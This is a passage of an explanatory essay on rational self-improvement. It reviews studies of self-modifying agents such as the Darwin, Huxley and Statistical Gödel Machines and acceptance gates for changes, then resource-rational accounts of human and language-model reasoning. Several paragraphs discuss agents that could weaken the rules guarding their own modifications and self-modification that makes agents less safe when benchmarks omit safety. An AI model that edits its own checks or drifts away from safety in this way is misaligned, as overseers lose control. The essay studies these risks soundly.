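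Whether this is a real loss depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care less about later steps, they have lost only the 0.1 they accepted. If they introduced the discount only to make planning manageable, they will have a worthless agent at step 45. The result also describes the worst case, and it assumes an agent that can change anything about itself at any time and that nobody can correct. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would decline like this, though they suspect that more realistic models of error would show similar growth.

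### Outgrowing the evidence

An agent that learns from data has the further problem of judging each change from a limited number of examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, illustrate this with an agent that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so degree 1 can split the range into two parts and degree 3 into four.

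Raising the polynomial's degree never worsens the best fit to the examples the agent already has, because the agent can still choose any polynomial of lower degree. An agent that judges itself by fit therefore has no reason to stop raising the degree. With 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even coin tosses, but it would then predict new tosses no better than chance.

The usual measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a set of models can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues consider the set of all models the agent could reach by modifying itself. They prove that the agent keeps a standard learning guarantee if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough whatever process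 produces the data.

The theorem concerns the combined set because limiting each version separately is not enough. An agent that holds one fixed model at a time always has a VC dimension of zero. But if it can switch to any model that fits its data, it is as flexible as an agent that holds all of the models at once.

The proof applies a classical theorem to this combined set, so its main novelty is the choice of set. The result concerns a worst-case guarantee, and an agent can lose that guarantee and still learn. Large neural networks often predict well even when worst-case theory gives no reason to expect it. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that a fixed network's success does not show that an agent that can keep expanding what it can fit will also predict well.

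Their remedy, the *two-gate rule*, accepts a change only if it passes both of these tests:

1. *Validation.* The new version's error on separate validation data is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the most that any measured error is likely to be off and τ is a chosen margin.
2. *Capacity.* All the new version's models belong to a set of limited VC dimension that someone fixed before looking at the validation data.

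Suppose measured errors are off by at most 2 percentage points and the margin is 1 point. A change must then cut the measured error by at least 5 points, which ensures that the true error falls by at least 1 point. If the agent starts with an error of 30 per cent and the best model in the permitted set has an error of 10 per cent, it can accept at most 20 changes. For a VC dimension of 20 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 57,500 validation examples to reach this precision, if its unspecified constant is set to 1.

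The rule rejects many real but small improvements, so it is consistent with Moser and colleagues' proof that no gate accepts every improvement and rejects everything else. It also relies on new data coming from the same source as the old, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the capacity of an agent that edits its own prompts and tools. The agent must also be unable to weaken the rule, but Wang and colleagues point out that any guard on the rule would itself need guarding, and they do not claim to have solved this problem.

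### A lifetime limit on mistakes

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits how far mistakes can accumulate over many changes by setting an error budget for its whole life. If the budget is 5 per cent, the first candidate change must pass a test that a useless change would pass at most 2.5 per cent of the time. The limit is 0.83 per cent for the second candidate, 0.42 per cent for the third, and 0.05/[k(k + 1)] for the kth. These limits add up to no more than 5 per cent however many candidates the system tests, so the chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful change is at most 5 per cent.

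Wu and colleagues tried this on a program that adjusts how finely it divides an interval when calculating integrals, to solve as many of 36 problems as possible. When the program adopted any change that looked good in eight quick comparisons, 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs included at least one mistaken change. When it used the error budget and fresh evidence for each decision, none of the runs included a mistaken change. The final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but this required about nine times as many comparisons.

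Most of the benefit seems to come from the fresh evidence. A version that tested every candidate at the 5 per cent level, with no lifetime budget, also made no mistakes, used fewer resources and ended marginally higher. In separate simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect. The budgeted version also missed more real improvements and ended with lower utility.

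As attempts accumulate, the tests become stricter and reject more real improvements. In these simulations, one kind of modest improvement had a 29 per cent chance of passing a test at the 5 per cent level, but a less than 5 per cent chance at the level set for the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues also prove that a system with such a budget will accept only finitely many changes if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from any one test can be.

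In a short demonstration on a learning system, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, then trained copies of it further at different learning rates. They tested the most promising copy against the original on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. Only the copy was right on 3,941 draws, and only the original was right on 954, so the system adopted the copy. The next candidate, trained from the adopted version, had scored 0.4 points better in development. On fresh draws, only the candidate was right 401 times and only the adopted version was right 405 times, so the system kept the adopted version. One accepted change shows that the procedure runs, but it is little evidence of the error rate over a long life. Wu and colleagues now treat their earlier, longer learning runs as exploratory because the statistical certificates for them are unresolved.

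This system can change its classifier's weights but not the test, the evaluation data or the error accounts. People also chose the list of learning rates. The certificate covers less than a Gödel machine's proof would, because it compares a candidate only with the present version and not with what further searching might have found.

### Keeping variants instead of approving changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not require a change to be an improvement at all. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, and replace proof with tests on programming tasks. Their agents write software. Each consists of a language model and the code around it, which supplies the model's instructions and tools and organises its work. The system starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

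1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have better odds, but every agent has some chance.
2. A language model reads the record of the parent's work, usually on a task it failed, and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
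5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had added a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and had begun making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose among them. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

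The archive matters because the best SWE-bench agent's lineage includes two changes that lowered the score. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both.

The Polyglot results also show the problem Wang and colleagues warn about. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 on both. Roughly a third of the apparent gain therefore came from choosing an agent that happened to suit those 50 tasks. The rest looks real. When Zhang and colleagues ran the SWE-bench agents with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of tasks and the best solved 59.5. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which its search had not used, though the best Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 on SWE-bench.

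The language model inside the agents stays fixed throughout, as do the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The agents get better at using a given model, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to let them retrain the model or change the search. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two related systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can already also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

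An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how good its offspring will be. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* calls the ability to produce good descendants *metaproductivity* and estimates it from the benchmark scores of all an agent's descendants. Suppose agent A solves 45 per cent of the tasks but its descendants average 40, while agent B solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 50. If both have the same number of offspring, the Darwin machine favours A as the next parent and the Huxley machine favours B. The Huxley method did better than earlier ones on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. The Decoder reports in *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* that this method, too, changes only the framework around the language model.

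This measure is closer to what a Gödel machine would calculate, because a Gödel machine values a rewrite partly for the later rewrites it makes possible. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* claims that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true metaproductivity of each line of agents would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes the measure as an approximation to that ideal. In practice, the system can only estimate a line's metaproductivity by creating and testing its members, so it must keep deciding whether to create new agents or test existing ones further.

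### Whether failures direct the edits

The Darwin machine usually bases each proposal on a task that the parent failed, so the agents appear to learn from their mistakes. Rong He (2026) tested this in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, using the public records of six runs and relying on the system's random choice of failed task. If the failure directs the edit, the new agent should solve that task more often than its parent's other failed tasks.

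Across 145 modifications, the new agents solved the chosen task 8.3 per cent of the time and the other failed tasks 11.6 per cent of the time. Chance could explain this gap. The test would have detected a true advantage of 10 percentage points about 96 per cent of the time, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

The machine's design may explain this. Its instructions call for a general improvement, and the agent that writes the new code never sees the failure. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines. Such a change could help every task equally, and this test would then show no direction. The result therefore does not show that the feedback was useless.

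In the Darwin machine's SWE-bench runs, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. To test whether selection alone could make scores rise with edits like these, Rong He simulated the runs using edits that help and harm equally on average, and kept the system's own rules for choosing parents.

| Version of the system | Highest score observed | Median highest score in simulation |
|---|---|---|
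| Full Darwin machine | 50% | 51% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% |
| No archive, latest working agent only | 23% | 24% |

This works because the edits vary so much. The study estimates that their effects have a standard deviation of 6.4 points for the full machine. If those effects are normally distributed around zero, the best of ten edits will gain about 10 points on average. A system that keeps returning to its best agents can therefore improve steadily even though the average edit gains nothing. The simulation's settings came from the same runs, so it shows that selection would be enough to produce these scores but doesn't rule out other causes.

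Letting the agents edit themselves did increase the share of new agents that worked at all. On SWE-bench, 49 per cent of self-edits produced a working agent, compared with 33 per cent when the first agent made every edit. Between the first and second halves of the run, the success rate of self-editing rose from 43 to 55 per cent, while the first agent's fell from 42 to 23 per cent as the code it had to edit became less like its own.

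An editor that sees failures can use them to direct its edits. In a controlled experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote its own instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong and the right answer. It then got that question right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for its other failures. But its overall score fell by 19 points on average, largely because the rewrites damaged a line that controlled the length and format of its answers. When the instructions contained planted mistakes, such as a rule to round results to the nearest ten, rewriting them raised the score by 5.4 points. Diagnosis seems to help when many failures share a cause that the editor can change. In a second experiment, where the editor could not change the answer format, the losses were much smaller, but rewriting sound instructions still did not improve scores on new questions.

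### How close these systems come to the rational self-improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine works mainly by selection. A language model proposes plausible changes to an agent's code, and tests select among the results. The system does not estimate a change's expected utility before making it, and the agents do not decide which of them become parents or which survive. The changes are still far from random, since about half of the self-edits on SWE-bench left a working program, and random changes to code would rarely do that.

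A defender of the maximising view can answer that selection may be the rational method. Under bounded optimality, a rule for keeping variants does not need a separate justification for each change. If predicting an edit's effect takes more computation than trying it, the best program for a given machine may well be one that tries edits and keeps those that work. This reply is fair, but it makes the whole system the candidate for rationality, including a selection rule that people wrote and the agents cannot change. Nobody has shown that this rule is the best available, or that an agent free to choose would adopt it.

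The other two systems each recover a different part of Schmidhuber's design. The Huxley machine tries to value a change by everything that follows from it, while the Statistical Gödel Machine accepts a change only on strong evidence. Combining the two would take a lot of computation, because the system would need strong evidence about whole lines of descendants. In the integration experiment, strong evidence about single changes already took nine times as many comparisons.

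These three systems don't test Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will turn into consistent maximisers of their own utility, because people decided what counted as better and no agent revised its preferences or removed an inconsistency from them. Holding each new version to the same external tests as the last gives some protection against the decline that Tětek and colleagues describe, but only in what the tests measure. An agent that did well on every benchmark task and badly later would pass, and Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent less safe with each generation.

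A rational self-improver should propose changes that help on average, even before any selection among them, and its proposals should get better as it does. Zhang and colleagues assume something close to this when they treat skill at programming as skill at self-improvement. Rong He found no sign that better agents made more beneficial edits in the SWE-bench run. However, those agents relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and a more capable model might do better.

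## Whether people and language models choose their computations well

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improve because they are selected by testing, without any of them calculating which change is worth making. Some psychologists think evolution and learning have shaped human thinking in a similar way, giving people mental habits that make good use of a limited brain, although nobody worked out which habits would be best. If intelligence means using limited computation well, people should have such habits, because they are the best-studied intelligent systems.

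*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) remarks that people's systematic errors disappoint psychologists, while their ability to solve a very wide range of problems efficiently inspires computer scientists. It suggests that limited computing resources explain both, because they force people to take shortcuts, which lead to errors, and have also forced them to become good at deciding where to use the resources they have.

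### Deriving a strategy from its costs

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a method. They take Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality and put a human brain in place of the machine, as Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, among others, had done in 2015. The best strategy for a single judgement or decision is then

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }, over every strategy h that the brain can carry out.

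Here u(result) is the value of the judgement or decision that the strategy leads to. The cost is what the person gives up by spending time and mental resources on it. The method has five steps:

1. Describe what a mental ability is for, as a problem with a correct solution.
2. Assume which algorithms the mind could use to approximate that solution, what their computations cost and how much accuracy is worth.
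3. Find the algorithm that makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If the predictions fail, revise the first or second step and repeat. Stop if the assumptions are already realistic, even if people still behave differently.

Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved the problem for most decisions, so people can apply a simple rule without carrying out the third step in their heads. Like Russell and Subramanian, they avoid the regress of deciding how to decide by leaving the choice of program to something other than the agent.

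People and other animals tend to choose an option about as often as it pays out, a habit called probability matching. Suppose one lever pays out 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. They tend to press the first lever about 70 per cent of the time, so they win on about 58 per cent of their tries (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They would win on 70 per cent if they always pressed the first lever. To explain this habit, Edward Vul and colleagues calculated how many mental simulations a limited agent should run before each decision.

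Suppose each simulation has a 70 per cent chance of favouring the first lever, and the agent presses whichever lever most of its simulations favour. With one simulation, it matches the probabilities, pressing the first lever 70 per cent of the time, and wins on 58 per cent of its tries. With three, it presses the first lever 78 per cent of the time and wins on 61 per cent of its tries. But if a simulation takes one unit of time and a press takes ten, probability matching is the better policy, because the agent wins 0.58/11 = 0.053 times per unit of time with one simulation and only 0.61/13 = 0.047 times with three.

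This conclusion depends heavily on the second step. An agent that could remember which lever pays out more often would need no simulations and would win 70 per cent of the time. The analysis therefore explains probability matching only if we have independent reason to think that people decide by simulation.

### Stopping close to a first guess

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them whether the United Nations had more or fewer African members than the number it stopped on. They then asked them to estimate how many it had. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had stopped on a high number, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the first number they have, the *anchor*, and adjust it too little.

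*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) investigates whether stopping early might be a good use of time. In its model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to her current estimate. She is more likely to accept the change if the new value is more probable and the current one is less probable. *Pause before action* applies the same model to a visual task.

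Suppose her first guess is 10 minutes from the right answer and each adjustment removes, on average, a fifth of the remaining error. If she loses 10 points for each minute of error, the first six adjustments save her 20, 16, 12.8, 10.2, 8.2 and 6.6 points. If she also loses 30 points for each second she takes, and an adjustment takes a quarter of a second, she loses 7.5 points per adjustment. She should therefore stop after five, when she is still 3.3 minutes short. If she lost 60 points per second instead, she should stop after two, when she is 6.4 minutes short. Her answers would be biased towards her first guess, but no other number of adjustments would earn her more points.

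To test the model, Lieder and colleagues asked people online to predict when a commuter would board a bus. Participants knew the timetable, when the commuter had reached the stop and when the bus had left on ten earlier days. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. The four conditions differed in whether participants lost 30 points for each second of thought and whether they lost 10 points for each unit of error. Everyone made 20 predictions in each condition. In a second experiment, participants first had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time, which served as an anchor.

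Lieder and colleagues analysed 24 participants in the first experiment and 43 in the second, after excluding people who had misunderstood the task and one with incomplete data. They estimated how far people moved from the anchor towards the true departure time, as a share of the distance between the two.

| Cost of time | Cost of error | Own anchor | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
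| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As the model predicts, people moved further when errors were heavily penalized and less far when time was. The percentages themselves are harder to interpret because the buses' delays were partly random. Even a perfect forecaster would have predicted a moderate delay on days when the bus turned out to be very late, so her estimates would also have seemed to stop short of the true value. The differences between conditions are better evidence, because the same people took part in all four conditions and the experimenters varied the pattern of delays independently of the penalties.

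However, many theories predict that people will take more care when errors are penalised more heavily. Lieder and colleagues report that more detailed comparisons also favour their model over rival accounts of anchoring. But they tested only two levels of each penalty, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating. People also seem to waste some effort. When they lost points for time but not for errors, the best policy was to click anywhere at once, yet they still moved about a fifth of the way towards the true time.

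### Deciding what to look at

A person making a plan has to choose what to think about and when to stop. A team of psychologists, including leading proponents of resource-rational analysis, observed these choices by hiding the information that a planner needs. Participants guided a cartoon spider through a web in three moves. Each place on the web held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, all equally likely, and participants could click on a place to reveal its value. Clicking didn't reduce their score, but they had to wait three seconds before clicking again.

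A smaller version of the task, with two routes and one hidden value on each, shows what good planning involves. Without clicking, the planner can expect 0 points from either route. The first click is worth 3.75 points, because half the time it reveals a gain, which averages 7.5, and otherwise the planner can take the other route and expect 0. If the first click reveals a gain or loss of 10, a second is worth nothing, because no result could improve the choice. If the first reveals a gain or loss of 5, the second has a one-in-four chance of improving the result by 5 points, so it is worth 1.25. A planner who would give up 1 point to avoid the wait should click again only after revealing a gain or loss of 5.

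The real web had 16 hidden values, which could be revealed in over four billion patterns. The team used a computer to find the best policy for various costs of clicking. In the first experiment, 95 participants earned an average of 0.92 points less per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random. About 82 per cent of their clicks explored a route that looked best so far, compared with 52 per cent for random clicking. The best policy also favours such routes. Participants were more likely to stop when one route had a clear lead over the next best, though the lead influenced them less than it should have. The optimal model gave the best predictions for 45 participants, and simpler rules that always explore the most promising route did so for 41.

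In an experiment with 298 participants, the team then changed where the large gains and losses were. If they are all at the start of the routes, a planner should check the start of each route before looking further along any of them. If they are all at the end, it is better to follow one route to its end before looking at another. Participants used the better strategy in each case. In a third experiment, 291 participants could click anywhere from their first click, and when the largest values were at the end of the routes, they most often looked there first.

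These results are stronger evidence than those on anchoring. Each simple search rule worked well in one kind of environment and badly in the others, but the optimal model predicted how people would change their approach. In seven of the eight environments the team tested, it predicted people's clicks better than flexible combinations of known shortcuts did.

The task also made good planning unusually easy. Participants practised it repeatedly with immediate feedback, and the screen kept a record of every value they had revealed. People who plan in their heads must remember what they have already considered, and may do much worse. It is also unclear how participants came so close to the best policy. Judging each click as if it were the last one before choosing a route does not explain this well, because that rule earned fewer points and predicted people's behaviour poorly.

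### Packing a knapsack

Real choices can be too complex for anyone to find the best answer reliably. In the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard, each item has a value and a weight, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight such problems, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. They paid for each attempt according to the value of the items packed.

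Participants found the best set in 37.4 per cent of attempts, whereas trying full knapsacks at random would be expected to succeed in 10 per cent. On average, their sets were worth 97.4 per cent as much as the best one, while a random full knapsack was worth 85.3 per cent. Success rates ranged from under 3 per cent on one problem to 74 per cent on another.

Murawski and Bossaerts relate this variation to how well a shortcut called the *greedy* method works. It adds items one at a time, starting with the highest value per kilogram. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and the items are a lamp worth £9 that weighs 6 kilograms and two clocks worth £7 each that weigh 5 kilograms each. The greedy method packs the lamp first, and then neither clock fits. But if someone packs one clock first, the greedy method adds the other, for a total of £14. Murawski and Bossaerts measure a problem's difficulty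 by how many items someone must pack before the greedy method can complete the best set, which is one in this case. People succeeded less often as this number rose, as they had in an earlier experiment with 124 people and the same problems.

Participants seemed to start greedily and then look for improvements, as some computer algorithms do. But they rarely removed wrong items they had added early. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that people forget why they chose those items and assume they had a good reason.

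People put more effort into harder problems but solve fewer of them correctly, according to the University of Melbourne's *How do humans solve the knapsack problem?*. *Carsten Murawski's research overview* reports that the same mathematical properties predict both how long people spend on a problem and how likely they are to solve it. Effort therefore increases with difficulty, but this is efficient only if the extra effort improves the result.

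Much of the searching in the 2016 experiment did not seem worthwhile. The average gain from further searching soon fell to zero, and participants spent most of their time searching after that point. They must have preferred, at least slightly, to stop searching, because they ended all but 12 of 320 attempts before the time ran out. Someone who weighs effort against results should stop once further effort brings no gain. Lieder and Griffiths cite a similar finding that people making simple perceptual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, gather more evidence than they should if they want to earn as much as possible per second.

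A defender of resource rationality can reply that the participants did not know that further searching would bring no gain. In 31 per cent of the cases where participants found the best set on their first attempt, they failed to find it on their second, which suggests that they often did not realise they had found it. Someone who is unsure whether they have the best set has some reason to keep looking, especially with nothing else to do until the attempt ends. The reply is fair, but it depends on what the participants expected to gain, which Murawski and Bossaerts did not measure.

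Murawski and Bossaerts also reject the defence that people need only behave as if they were maximising. They argue that if finding the best option is intractable, a person's preferences are effectively incomplete, so the maximising model has no full ranking to represent. This counts against perfect rationality as a description of people, but less clearly against bounded optimality, which requires only the best packing method a human brain can carry out. Murawski and Bossaerts do not work out what that method is, so their results cannot show how far people fall short of it.

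### Whether the costs can explain anything

Apparent mistakes are easy to explain after the fact. People who adjust their estimates even when errors lose them no points may dislike being wrong. People who spend too long on a knapsack problem may enjoy it, and those who give up too soon may find thinking unpleasant. If a theorist can see the behaviour first and then freely decide how much people mind errors and effort, any behaviour will count as the best use of limited computation. Bales makes the same criticism of expected utility theory, because every pattern of choice maximises some utility function.

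However, a single observation does put some limits on the costs. If the bus forecaster above stops after five adjustments, each adjustment must cost her between 6.6 and 8.2 points. If the penalty for errors then doubles, she should make eight or nine adjustments. If she makes only six, some part of the theory is wrong, because a cost per adjustment high enough to explain the six would be too high to explain the original five.

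Researchers can answer the objection by measuring the costs separately or fixing them in advance. Lieder and colleagues set the costs of time and error themselves, though participants may also have had private costs. The planning team preregistered its main analyses, estimated each participant's cost of clicking from some rounds, and used that estimate to predict their clicks in others. The cost of a click mainly affects how much information is worth revealing, so adjusting this cost alone could not easily explain why people looked at the start of the routes in one environment and at the end in another.

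A theorist can also adjust the list of computations that the mind can perform. In the third planning experiment, people preferred to look at places in the order the spider would reach them, even when a different order would have been equally informative. In a fourth experiment, 93 participants planned a road trip and looked up hotel prices along the way. The optimal model predicted their behaviour best only after the team added this preference. Since the preference had already appeared in the third experiment, the fourth gives some confirmation that it is real, but does not show what causes it. The team suggests that people find it easier to imagine what an action will lead to than to work backwards from a result. This is plausible, but testing it would require measuring the difficulty directly, perhaps by timing people as they plan in each direction.

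Other errors do not seem to save any effort. Critics of resource-rational analysis cite belief polarisation, in which evidence against a belief that is central to someone's identity makes her hold it more strongly. A cult member might become more convinced after the world fails to end on the predicted day. Strengthening her belief takes more thought than ignoring the evidence would, and it makes the belief less accurate. A defender of the analysis could say that the belief serves another purpose, such as keeping her friends, but would need independent evidence for this.

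Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes move from using resource-rational analysis as a method to claiming that people really are resource-rational. But Lieder and Griffiths also write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are". In their reply to Rahnev and other critics, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) call the analysis a methodological advance that can help explain how people think, why they differ and how they could improve.

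If resource-rational analysis is only a method, researchers can reasonably revise their assumptions about the resources each computation uses until the model fits. But the fit is then no evidence that people use their brains well, because the third step of the method is to assume that they do. Only predictions that could have failed provide such evidence. The planning experiments tested several, and most succeeded, but only on a simple task that participants had practised.

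### Testing language models in the same way

None of these experiments included a language model, so they don't show whether these models use computation where it is most useful. In one respect, this should be easier to test in models than in people. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and an experimenter can count the *tokens*, or pieces of text, it produces. With people, the experimenter has to infer mental effort from clicks and response times.

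Evidence that a model reasons for longer about harder questions would not be enough to show that it chooses its computations well. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly depends on the length of its reasoning as follows.

| Type of question | Correct after 100 tokens | Correct after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99% |
| Hard | 30% | 70% |
| Nearly hopeless | 2% | 3% |

If a correct answer is worth 100 points and every 100 tokens subtract 1 point, the additional 900 tokens subtract 9 points. They gain 40 points on a hard question but only 1 point on an easy or nearly hopeless one. An efficient model would therefore reason at length only about the hard questions. A model that did so about the easy ones would be *overthinking*, or continuing to compute when this hardly improves the answer. A model whose reasoning grew steadily longer with difficulty would also waste tokens,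 because it would use the most on the questions it was least likely to get right. Neither kind of waste can be detected from an average cost per task, such as ARC Prize publishes for its puzzles.

Even an efficient model might not be choosing its own computations. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies theories of how people monitor their own thinking to language models, distinguishes metareasoning from *meta-learning*. Metareasoning allocates computation while an agent is thinking, whereas meta-learning structures an agent's learning, using regularities in its environment to make better use of limited data.

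Suppose developers train a model with the points above, rewarding correct answers and deducting points for every token. The model could learn to answer arithmetic questions briefly and geometry questions at length because this earned the most points in training. It could do so without estimating whether more reasoning would help with the current question. Its efficiency would then come from its training. If a user or developer limited the length of its reasoning, part of the efficiency would come from that person's decision.

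One could separate these explanations by changing the penalties, as Lieder and colleagues did with the bus forecasts. If the experimenter told the model that it would now lose 50 points for every 100 tokens, the additional 900 tokens would lose it 450 points, more than any answer is worth. The model should then answer every question briefly, but if its habits were fixed, it would still reason at length about geometry. Brief answers would indicate that it was responding to the new penalty, though its training might have taught it to do this too. The test would be more convincing with penalties and types of question that had not appeared in training.

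How much the difference matters depends on the definition of rationality. Under bounded optimality, a good habit is fully rational whatever its origin. Under metalevel rationality, a habit falls short if it suits most questions but not the present one. The same applies to people if Lieder and Griffiths are right that most human strategies come from evolution and learning rather than from people's own choices.

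Whether more capable models make more consistent choices is a separate question that bears on Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will come to obey the axioms of expected utility theory. An experimenter could ask each model to choose between every pair of three options, varying the order and wording, and count how often its preferences are circular, as when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular, so a model that chose at random would have circular preferences 25 per cent of the time. A lower rate in more capable models would support Omohundro's prediction but would not show that they use computation well, because a model that always picked the option that came first in the alphabet would never have circular preferences, however bad its choices were. An agent can also make good use of limited computation and still violate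 one of the axioms, as Camara's greedy rule does.
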